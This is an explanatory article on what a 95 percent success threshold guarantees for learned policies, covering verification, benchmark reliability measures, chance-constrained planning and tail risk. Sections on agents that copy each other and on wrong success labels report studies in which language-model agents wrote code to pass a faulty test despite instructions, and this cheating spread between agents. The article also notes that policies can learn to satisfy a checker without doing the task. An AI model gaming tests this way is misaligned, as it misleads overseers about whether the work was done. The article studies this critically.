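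In the smallest example, the state is a number from 0 to 4, and the policy never reaches state 2. An attacker who makes state 1 look like state 2 raises the probability of reaching state 2 from 0 to 1. In the corridor, by contrast, an attacker who could make the robot go fast or slow at will could not push its reach probability below 0.957, the value for "fast". The calculation requires a complete model of the environment and a limit on what the attacker can change, so it does not cover an attacker who tampers with the floor.

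Finally, the policy may change after the check. A proof or test result covers only the version that was checked, so each updated policy must be checked again. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their model of the environment and verify their behaviour against it as they learn, so that they can detect and correct deviations from the specification. It presents this as a research programme, not a finished method.

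### The dispute over proofs in open environments

Researchers disagree about whether such proofs could make powerful AI systems safe in open environments, where nobody can list everything that might happen. David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposing systems with three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model. To be cautious, the world model should include more possibilities than can really occur, where feasible.

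In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that this only moves the problem, because one would still have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer people to spend that time studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules from which to derive strong guarantees. He adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions.

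Nora Ammann answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model does not have to be complete or exact, as long as everything in it is true. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. A range for the robot's probability of breaking works the same way, but a range wide enough to be safe may guarantee very little. If we know only that "slow" breaks the robot with probability at most 0.05, the guarantee falls to 0.30/0.35 = 0.857. If we cannot rule out a blocked corridor, it falls to 0. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that anyone can find models that are both true and informative for the problems that matter, and asks for a demonstration.

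For example, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is harmless to humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that a safety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more feasible, but it wouldn't show that the listed sequences are harmless. Ammann suggests going further by proving that a virus cannot enter human cells, checking each of its proteins against those on the cell surface. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies and that it is too hard at present.

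Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations stop matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but monitoring still makes sense because the proof depends on the model being accurate.

Monitoring usually catches large changes quickly, but a change just big enough to break a 95 percent threshold can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the probability that a robot breaks in a fleet of slow robots has risen from 0.01 to 0.02. A betting test like the one for test runs, which doubles its stake at each breakage and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after every other attempt, would need roughly 800 attempts to raise the alarm, and about 16 robots would break in that time. If the probability had risen to 0.5, the same test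 would usually raise the alarm within about ten attempts.

The two sides are closer on where such proofs should be used. Ammann recommends them for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but considers them unsuitable for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one tool among several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research aims but says they remain hard to build.

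The largest test of the idea so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, which also paid for part of Schnitzer and colleagues' work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones and would instead build broader tools for mathematical proof, perhaps starting with a formally verified firewall. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such proofs had become less likely, and that the first applications would be in cybersecurity. Software is an easier place to start because its rules are written down, so success there would not settle the dispute about the physical world. The programme, which is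 due to end in late 2027, also aims to support applications such as balancing an energy grid, which would be a better test.

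## What does 95 percent promise about one situation, or about many runs?

Even if a policy's reach probability is 0.95, we may learn little from it about one particular corridor. Suppose a building has 100 corridors and two robots. The first sometimes slips, and it crosses any corridor with probability 0.95. The second never slips but can't climb a door sill, so it always crosses the 95 corridors without a sill and never crosses the other five. In a corridor picked at random, each robot succeeds with probability 0.95.

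They differ when the same corridor has to be crossed repeatedly. If every run begins with an undamaged robot, the slipping robot succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66 in every corridor. For the sill robot, that probability is 1 in most corridors and 0 in the rest. Averaged over all the corridors, the probabilities that every run succeeds are:

| Runs in the same corridor | Slipping robot | Sill robot |
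|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Both robots meet a threshold of 0.95 on the average, but the sill robot fails to meet it when it applies to each start separately. Which robot is more useful depends on what the owner can do about failures. If a slipping robot fails, a replacement will probably get across, and the probability that at least one of the two succeeds is 0.9975, whereas a second sill robot would stop at the same sill. However, one trial shows whether the sill robot can cross a given corridor, and it never fails if the owner keeps it out of the five bad ones.

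The difference also affects testing. If each run of the 59-run test takes place in a new, randomly chosen corridor, each robot has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tester uses one corridor for all 59 runs, the slipping robot's chance is still 5 percent, but the sill robot's chance rises to 95 percent.

### Using the policy many times

If runs are independent, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 runs. The original corridor robot reaches that point at 16 runs under "fast" and 22 under "slow". Over 50 runs, "slow" has a 19 percent chance of succeeding every time.

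For a 0.95 probability that 50 runs all succeed, each run must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.999. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take nearly 3,000 test runs without a failure.

A buyer might ask only that at least 95 of the next 100 runs succeed. A policy with a reach probability of exactly 0.95 manages this only about 62 percent of the time. The figure is 75 percent for "fast" and 90 percent for "slow". Longer batches don't help a policy that is exactly at the threshold. Its chance of at least 950 successes in 1,000 runs is about 54 percent, and keeps falling towards one half as the batch grows. To be 95 percent sure of at least 95 successes in 100 runs, the buyer needs a policy with a reach probability of about 0.974.

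### Failures that arrive together

These calculations assume independent runs, but copies of a policy share its faults. If glare makes the network misjudge a distance, every robot running that network is likely to make the same mistake in the same glare.

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.99 on dry days and 0.59 on wet ones, and one day in ten is wet. Its average is again 0.95. This is how a day's work would compare with that of a robot whose runs are independent:

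| Event on a single day | Independent runs | One wet day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 14 runs all succeed | 49% | 78% |
| At least 95 of 100 runs succeed | 62% | 90% |
| More than 20 of 100 runs fail | less than 0.0001% | 10% |
| A robot and its replacement both fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

On most days fewer robots fail than would if the runs were independent, but on a wet day about 41 in 100 fail. A replacement robot also helps much less, because whatever stopped the first one is probably still there.

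Linked failures make tests unreliable too. If the tester does all 59 runs on one randomly chosen day, this robot passes about half the time instead of 5 percent of the time, because the day is usually dry.

However the failures are linked, the probability that at least one of n runs fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. So if each run succeeds with probability p, all n succeed with probability at least 1 − n(1 − p). For 50 runs and a target of 0.95, p = 0.999 is therefore enough even if the designer doesn't know how the failures are linked, and this is almost exactly what the calculation for independent runs gave. But the bound limits only the chance that any run fails, and when failures do occur, there could be one or fifty.

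### Agents that copy each other

Glare and wet floors affect several robots at once, but one failed run can also cause another to fail. This can happen with language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by writing text and code and using software tools. Developers train many such models partly by reinforcement learning. The policy is the model and the software around it. The start state is the task and everything the agent can read when it begins, which may include other agents' work.

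In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. If we count cheating as a bad state, this is a reach-avoid task. Agents based on gpt-5.6-luna, whose weights stayed the same throughout, cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

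A simple Markov chain shows what these rates could do to an average. Imagine a long line of agents, each of which sees only the previous agent's work. If x is the long-run share of cheats, then

x = 0.94x + 0.04(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.40. The first agent cheats with probability 0.04, the tenth with probability 0.26, and later ones with probabilities approaching 0.40. A test of agents that had seen only honest work would give a success rate of 96 percent, and would badly overestimate how the line performs.

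Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of these agents may not have been copying, since in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

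Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better and held cheating in the networks at 12 percent after three rounds.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But in one experiment, a third of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted.

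### Succeeding every time on the same task

Most benchmarks for language-model agents report the share of tasks completed, which is an average over start states. That average can't distinguish an agent like the slipping robot from one like the sill robot. A measure called pass^k can help tell them apart. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The two columns of probabilities for the slipping and sill robots are their pass^k values. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is useful when somebody can pick out a successful attempt.

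To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs it n times, counts the c successes, and computes

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of such choices that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), which takes the measure from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs with k = 8. Only one of the 45 possible choices contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2 percent. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. But an agent that succeeds with probability 0.8 has a 17 percent chance of eight successes in a row. The formula is right on average, but it is very noisy for a single task when k is close to n. Nine successes would have given 20 percent, and ten would have given 100 percent.

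*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them in every run, in some runs or in none. This sorting shows how much of an average comes from tasks the agent solves only in some runs.

The share of questions a model answers correctly on every attempt does not determine its success rate per attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate per attempt would be about 91 percent if every question were equally hard for it, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625, but 62.5 percent if it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong. Even for a single question, five correct answers out of five support a threshold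 of only 0.55 at 95 percent confidence.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The sill robot would score 1 and the slipping robot 0.81. Because an agent that failed every task would also score 1, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

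Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. An overall score, which also covered how agents reacted to disturbances and how accurate their confidence was, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose much faster. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

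They also tested whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. An agent that can do this can hand those tasks to a person, much as the owner can keep the sill robot away from sills. The agents' average confidence had come closer to their success rates, but on GAIA, recent models were no better than earlier ones at identifying their wrong answers.

Some apparent failures come from the benchmark itself. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If the key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer is marked as failing every time, and its results look the same as those of an agent that can't do the task.

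### How long a task can be

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of agents' progress. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them in minutes.

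METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR usually runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is where the same curve crosses 80 percent.

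We can use the curve to see what a 95 percent threshold would mean. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives it an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours. If we take 16 hours as the 50 percent horizon, these two figures give β = 1, and the rest of the curve follows:

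| Success probability | Implied task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

So a model known for 16-hour tasks would meet a 95 percent threshold only on tasks of less than an hour. The last rows are rough extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models. The extrapolations assume that difficulty rises with length, so the 10 minutes in the last row could be far off.

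Estimates of long time horizons are also uncertain, in their case because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A time horizon also averages over dissimilar tasks. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task is therefore often far from 50 percent. If the chance were 50 percent on every task in this range, the probability of eight successes in a row on the same task would be 0.4 percent. With METR's thirds,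 it is about 33 percent on average, nearly all of it from tasks the model is assumed always to solve. That assumption rests on six successes in six runs, which a model that succeeds with probability 0.9 would achieve 53 percent of the time.

### Success on different kinds of work

METR's original tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but do worse where the work requires judgement. When models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

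Success varies just as widely inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. A breakdown by type of task, with three further categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), shows how much these averages combine:

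| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

The average success rate over such tasks can change even if the agents don't. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are writing code for systems that run models, agents with these rates succeed on 52 percent of them. If four fifths are monitoring, they succeed on 68 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. No mixture of these six kinds of work would reach 95 percent, since the highest rate is 79 percent.

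The choice of tasks matters even more when comparing benchmarks with everyday work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He finds that horizons projected from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four that messier tasks could explain. His comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons, because METR's measurements did not reach that far. The comparison is a good reason not to apply an 80 percent horizon from METR's tasks to a company's own work, though it does not show that METR's results are wrong for those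 tasks.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task avoids some of these problems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate measures instead of a combined score, and minimum results set before testing begins. With six kinds of task and a threshold of 0.95, the simplest version would require 59 runs of each kind, 354 in total, without a failure. An agent whose success rate is below 0.95 on any one kind would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. But an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on every kind would have only a 3 percent chance of passing, so a practical version would have to allow some failures.

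## What may happen in the runs that fail?

A threshold of 0.95 limits how many runs fail but not how badly. A delivery robot can meet it whether the failing 5 percent of runs end in a late arrival or in hitting a pedestrian. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021) makes this criticism of probability limits in general, which usually deal with yes-or-no events, such as a collision, and ignore the tail of the cost distribution, which contains the rare runs with very high costs.

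A constraint can ignore the severity of violations even if the learner records it during training. Belzner and Wirsing's learner counts violations, and they note that a violation's cost could also reflect its severity. But their constraint only checks whether a run's total cost is zero, so a scratch and a crash would still count the same.

### Using up the allowance

If a policy must also save time or energy, an optimiser can benefit from using the failures that the threshold permits. Suppose the corridor robot has to meet a threshold of 0.95 in as few attempts as possible. Then "fast" is better than "slow" because it averages 1.06 attempts instead of 3.2, although it breaks 4.3 percent of robots instead of 3.2 percent. Over 1,000 runs, it saves about 2,160 attempts and breaks ten more robots, or one for every 210 attempts saved. The threshold does not account for the value of a robot, which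 determines whether the saving is worth the extra breakages.

Suppose "fast" is replaced by a reckless action that crosses in one attempt with probability 0.80 and otherwise breaks the robot. A robot that is always reckless would miss the threshold. But it can toss a weighted coin before each run, so that it is reckless in 10.6 percent of runs and slow in the rest. Its reach probability is then exactly 0.95. The average number of attempts falls only from 3.23 to 2.99, and one more robot breaks for every 13 attempts saved.

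*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) shows that such coin tosses are a general feature of these problems. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, one can construct an optimal policy that meets a probability limit by choosing at random, before the run, between at most two deterministic policies.

If failing is cheap, an optimiser may use the allowance by not trying at all. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a robot that had to reach a target among obstacles within 15 steps. It had to succeed with probability at least 0.6 and move as little as possible. They compared the standard method, which minimises the average cost of all runs, with a new one that ignores the cost of failed runs. These were the average costs over 1,000 simulated runs in each of four layouts:

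| Layout | Standard: failed runs | Standard: successful runs | New: failed runs | New: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the standard method, failed runs had almost no cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. The successful runs took long, careful routes. Lowering the required success probability did not reduce the cost of these successful runs, and only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start. Under the new method, the robot always set out, and when it failed, it was because it took short cuts close to obstacles.

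A higher threshold allows a policy to give up in fewer runs. If the slow corridor robot could switch itself off at the start, it could do so in up to 38 percent of runs and still meet a threshold of 0.6, but in only 1.8 percent at a threshold of 0.95.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, similarly let the user set the least acceptable success probability, and the planner then minimises the average cost of the runs that succeed. They prove that the best policy has to depend on the cost so far. In the corridor, for instance, the robot could go slow seven times and then be reckless. It would succeed with probability 0.955, and its successful runs would take 3.00 attempts on average, compared with 3.03 for the coin toss before the run. This criterion stops rewarding the robot for giving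 up at the start, but still rewards it for gambling. It also ignores the cost of failed runs, which makes sense for the battery charge of a crashed drone but not for the damage the drone does.

### After failure is certain

The corridor robot cannot do anything after it breaks, but many systems can still act after they fail. Suppose instead that a damaged robot can either stop or scrape along the wall to the far end. In both cases the run has already failed the requirement to reach the goal without breaking first, so the formula doesn't constrain what the policy does next. If the robot must also clear the corridor quickly, the optimised policy will scrape along the wall.

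The fishery example in Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues has higher stakes. The task is to catch as much fish as possible over 100 periods and keep the stock above 13 units throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. When the stock is in danger, the optimal policy catches whatever is left. An older method penalizes every period below the limit, which protects the stock for most of the run. Near the end, when few periods remain to be penalized, its policy crashes the stock to catch more fish. The optimal policy catches 130 units, against 122 for the older method.

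The paper calls such policies controversial. It says the formulation suits systems that start afresh after each run, and constraints that no longer matter once the system has broken them. A fishery does not start afresh, and its constraints still matter after they are broken.

Planning researchers call a state from which the goal is out of reach a dead end. One way to deal with dead ends is to charge a fixed penalty D for entering one, but Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out an odd consequence. Imagine a state whose only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

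ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which makes it worse than a dead end, even though the robot could still succeed from there. They therefore let the agent pay D and give up whenever continuing would cost at least as much. This is reasonable in their example of a concert in another city, where missing the concert costs no more than the ticket.

Giving up is riskier if the model may be wrong about what is possible. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) studies games in which a player cannot force a win. A player who keeps trying may win anyway, for example because the model gives the opponent more possible moves than real opponents have. A specification can require such an effort, and the objective of Pan and colleagues partly does, by maximising the success probability wherever the threshold cannot be met.

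### Limits that look wrong halfway through

Even before a run fails, a limit set at the start can justify a choice that looks wrong later. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause 10 units of damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time.

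The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks there and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, so always taking tunnel A stays within the limit. The best policy therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

The coin-tossing robot has the same problem. Once the coin comes up reckless, the robot succeeds with probability 0.80, and the policy meets the threshold only because of the runs in which the coin came up slow. The robot also has to remember the result. If it tossed the same coin again before every attempt, each toss could come up reckless, and its reach probability would fall to 0.921.

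A limit can also become stricter during a run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in certain states on average. Half of the runs enter a part of the system where the share is 20 percent, so the other half must keep it to 5 percent. In that other half, the policy has to avoid an action that seems better, to offset the higher share in a part of the system that those runs can no longer enter.

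*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that the original plan stays optimal if decisions can depend on the probability distribution over all states as well as on the current state. This resolves the contradiction mathematically, but the rover would still drive into the rocks. Ho and colleagues instead reapply the limit at every later step, so the rover takes tunnel B after a report of rocks. In their tests, this gave competitive rewards without the self-destructive behaviour.

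However, a probability threshold that is applied again at every step needs an exception for states where the robot can no longer succeed. A broken robot has no chance of success, so without the exception, no policy that risks breaking the robot could meet 0.95 in every later state. With the exception, "slow" passes and the coin-tossing policy does not.

### When "good" is the wrong label

All of this assumes that runs labelled as successes really are successes. Suppose the corridor has a sensor at the far end, and pieces of a broken robot sometimes slide past it. If the true success rate is s and the checker accepts a share a of all failures, the measured rate is

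m = s + a(1 − s), so s = (m − a)/(1 − a).

A measured rate of 0.95 can then mean very different things:

| Share of failures the checker accepts | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 |

More test runs make the measured rate more precise but don't correct the checker's errors. If we know that the checker accepts half of all failures, we can raise the required measured rate from 0.95 to 0.975, which takes 119 runs without a recorded failure instead of 59. If we don't know how many it accepts, we have to inspect some of the accepted runs by other means. With a measured rate of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.90, about 5.3 percent of accepted runs are false successes, so a random sample of 56 accepted runs has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Model checkers and certificates have the same weakness, because they prove that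 a run enters a state labeled "good", and that label may cover states that aren't good.

Training against a checker can also change the share of failures that the checker accepts, because it rewards any accepted behaviour. A policy that learned to trigger the sensor without crossing would have a measured rate of 1 and a true rate of 0.

Agents can also satisfy a checker without doing the task even if they haven't been retrained. In Vaid's 2026 experiments with a faulty test, described earlier, a checker that only ran the tests would have counted cheats as successes and honest work as failures. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted would have scored 94 percent, entirely by cheating. Vaid planted the fault, so the experiments do not show how common such faults are in practice.

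### A separate limit on catastrophes

The most direct way to deal with severity is to add a second requirement, such as

P≥0.95 [ F goal ] and P≤0.001 [ F injury ].

Suppose one in ten breakages under "fast" injures somebody, but only one in a hundred under "slow". The probability of an injury is then 0.43 percent for "fast" and 0.03 percent for "slow", so only "slow" passes. The optimiser can still use up each allowance, but it can no longer reduce late deliveries by exceeding the allowance for injuries.

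The extra requirement takes much more testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of injury is at most 0.001 takes 2,995 runs without an injury, and someone has to list the catastrophes beforehand.

Finding a policy is also harder. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most methods do not directly solve problems with a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. One common approximation instead limits the sum of the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at each step. This sum can overstate the risk, because a run that spends ten steps in unsafe states counts ten times. On a steering task with a required safety of 0.6, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues found a policy with a cost of 4,122, while the approximation led to a cost of 5,822. In the fishery, the approximation would have ruled out every policy.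 The loss shrinks as the required safety approaches 1, if the system can achieve that, so the approximation suits strict limits on catastrophes better than loose ones.

### Measuring the worst runs

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over a fixed share of the worst runs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, contrast it with value at risk, which for a share of 5 percent is the mildest outcome among the worst 5 percent of runs. Suppose a late delivery counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 100:

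| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 5% | 4% |
| Crashes | 0% | 1% |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20.8 |

Both policies succeed in 95 percent of runs, so a probability threshold does not distinguish them, and neither does value at risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, but only because someone has decided that a crash is a hundred times as bad as a late delivery.

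If every run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, CVaR adds little. CVaR for the worst 5 percent of runs is their average score, which is 0 for every policy that fails at least 5 percent of the time. A learner that maximises it therefore gets no useful signal until its policy's failure rate is already below 5 percent.

Training on the tail is slow even with graded losses. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that the usual methods discard all but the worst runs, so at the 5 percent level only 50 of every 1,000 runs contribute. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that the learner does not learn from what went well in the best runs, a problem known as blindness to success. *Return Capping* proposes a method that uses all the runs.

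With a complete model, the difficulty depends on what has to be computed. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an efficient method for a single outcome measured when the run reaches a target, but prove that the problem becomes NP-hard with several kinds of outcome. For costs that add up along the way, Meggendorfer's *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) found the calculation feasible on several models of moderate size. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that if a run can both gain and lose along the way, the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem, which was still open at the time, asks whether every term of a sequence defined by a linear recurrence is non-negative.

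### Success first, or a price on failure

Another option is to make success as likely as possible and use cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues propose this for tasks such as climbing Mount Everest, where no saving in cost could make up for a fatal accident. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, uses a similar rule and averages the cost over successful runs only. In the corridor, this rule picks "slow", and adding a quicker but riskier action would not change that.

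However, the rule accepts any increase in cost for even a tiny gain in the probability of success. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) compares a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The rule picks the first. It also does nothing to make the remaining failures less severe.

Freire and Delgado instead give each run a bounded utility that falls as its cost rises, and add a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. Suppose the utilities of the lowest and highest possible costs differ by 1. Any K above 1 ranks every successful run above every failed one. With K above 89, the policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 beats the one that succeeds with probability 0.89, whatever their costs. At K = 1, a policy that always succeeds can lose to one that has a much lower cost but succeeds only slightly more than half the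 time.

The designer can therefore choose how much cost to accept for a higher probability of success, but has to understand what K implies. The best policy must also track the cost so far, which *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs* describes as a disadvantage. Since all failed runs miss the same bonus, a crash counts for more than a late delivery only if it has its own cost.

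A simple penalty per failure is easier to understand but gives less control over the success rate. If the only actions are slow and reckless, the robot chooses slow when the penalty for breaking is above 13 attempts. With a lower penalty, it is always reckless and succeeds with probability 0.80. Roche and colleagues criticise penalties because they let the user control the balance between success and cost only indirectly.

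### The case for a plain threshold

Many of these remedies require someone to say how many late deliveries are as bad as one injury. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) avoids this by using a threshold. Its planner looks for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. The idea comes from engineering risky systems, where people regard a full utility model as infeasible or undesirable. A manufacturer and a regulator who disagree about how to weigh injuries against late deliveries may still agree on a success rate.

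A plain threshold is also easier to check, because an outsider can count successes without knowing the policy's losses. An average loss is much harder to test. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash with a loss of 100, crashes add 0.1 to the average loss, twice as much as late deliveries in 5 percent of runs. But the 59-run test would probably not include a crash.

The allowance for failure is most dangerous when an optimiser uses all of it to minimise cost. A developer can avoid this by training the policy solely to maximise its probability of success, and using the threshold only to accept or reject the trained policy. Training then doesn't reward deliberate failure. It also doesn't reward stopping safely after a failure, so safe stopping still needs a separate requirement.
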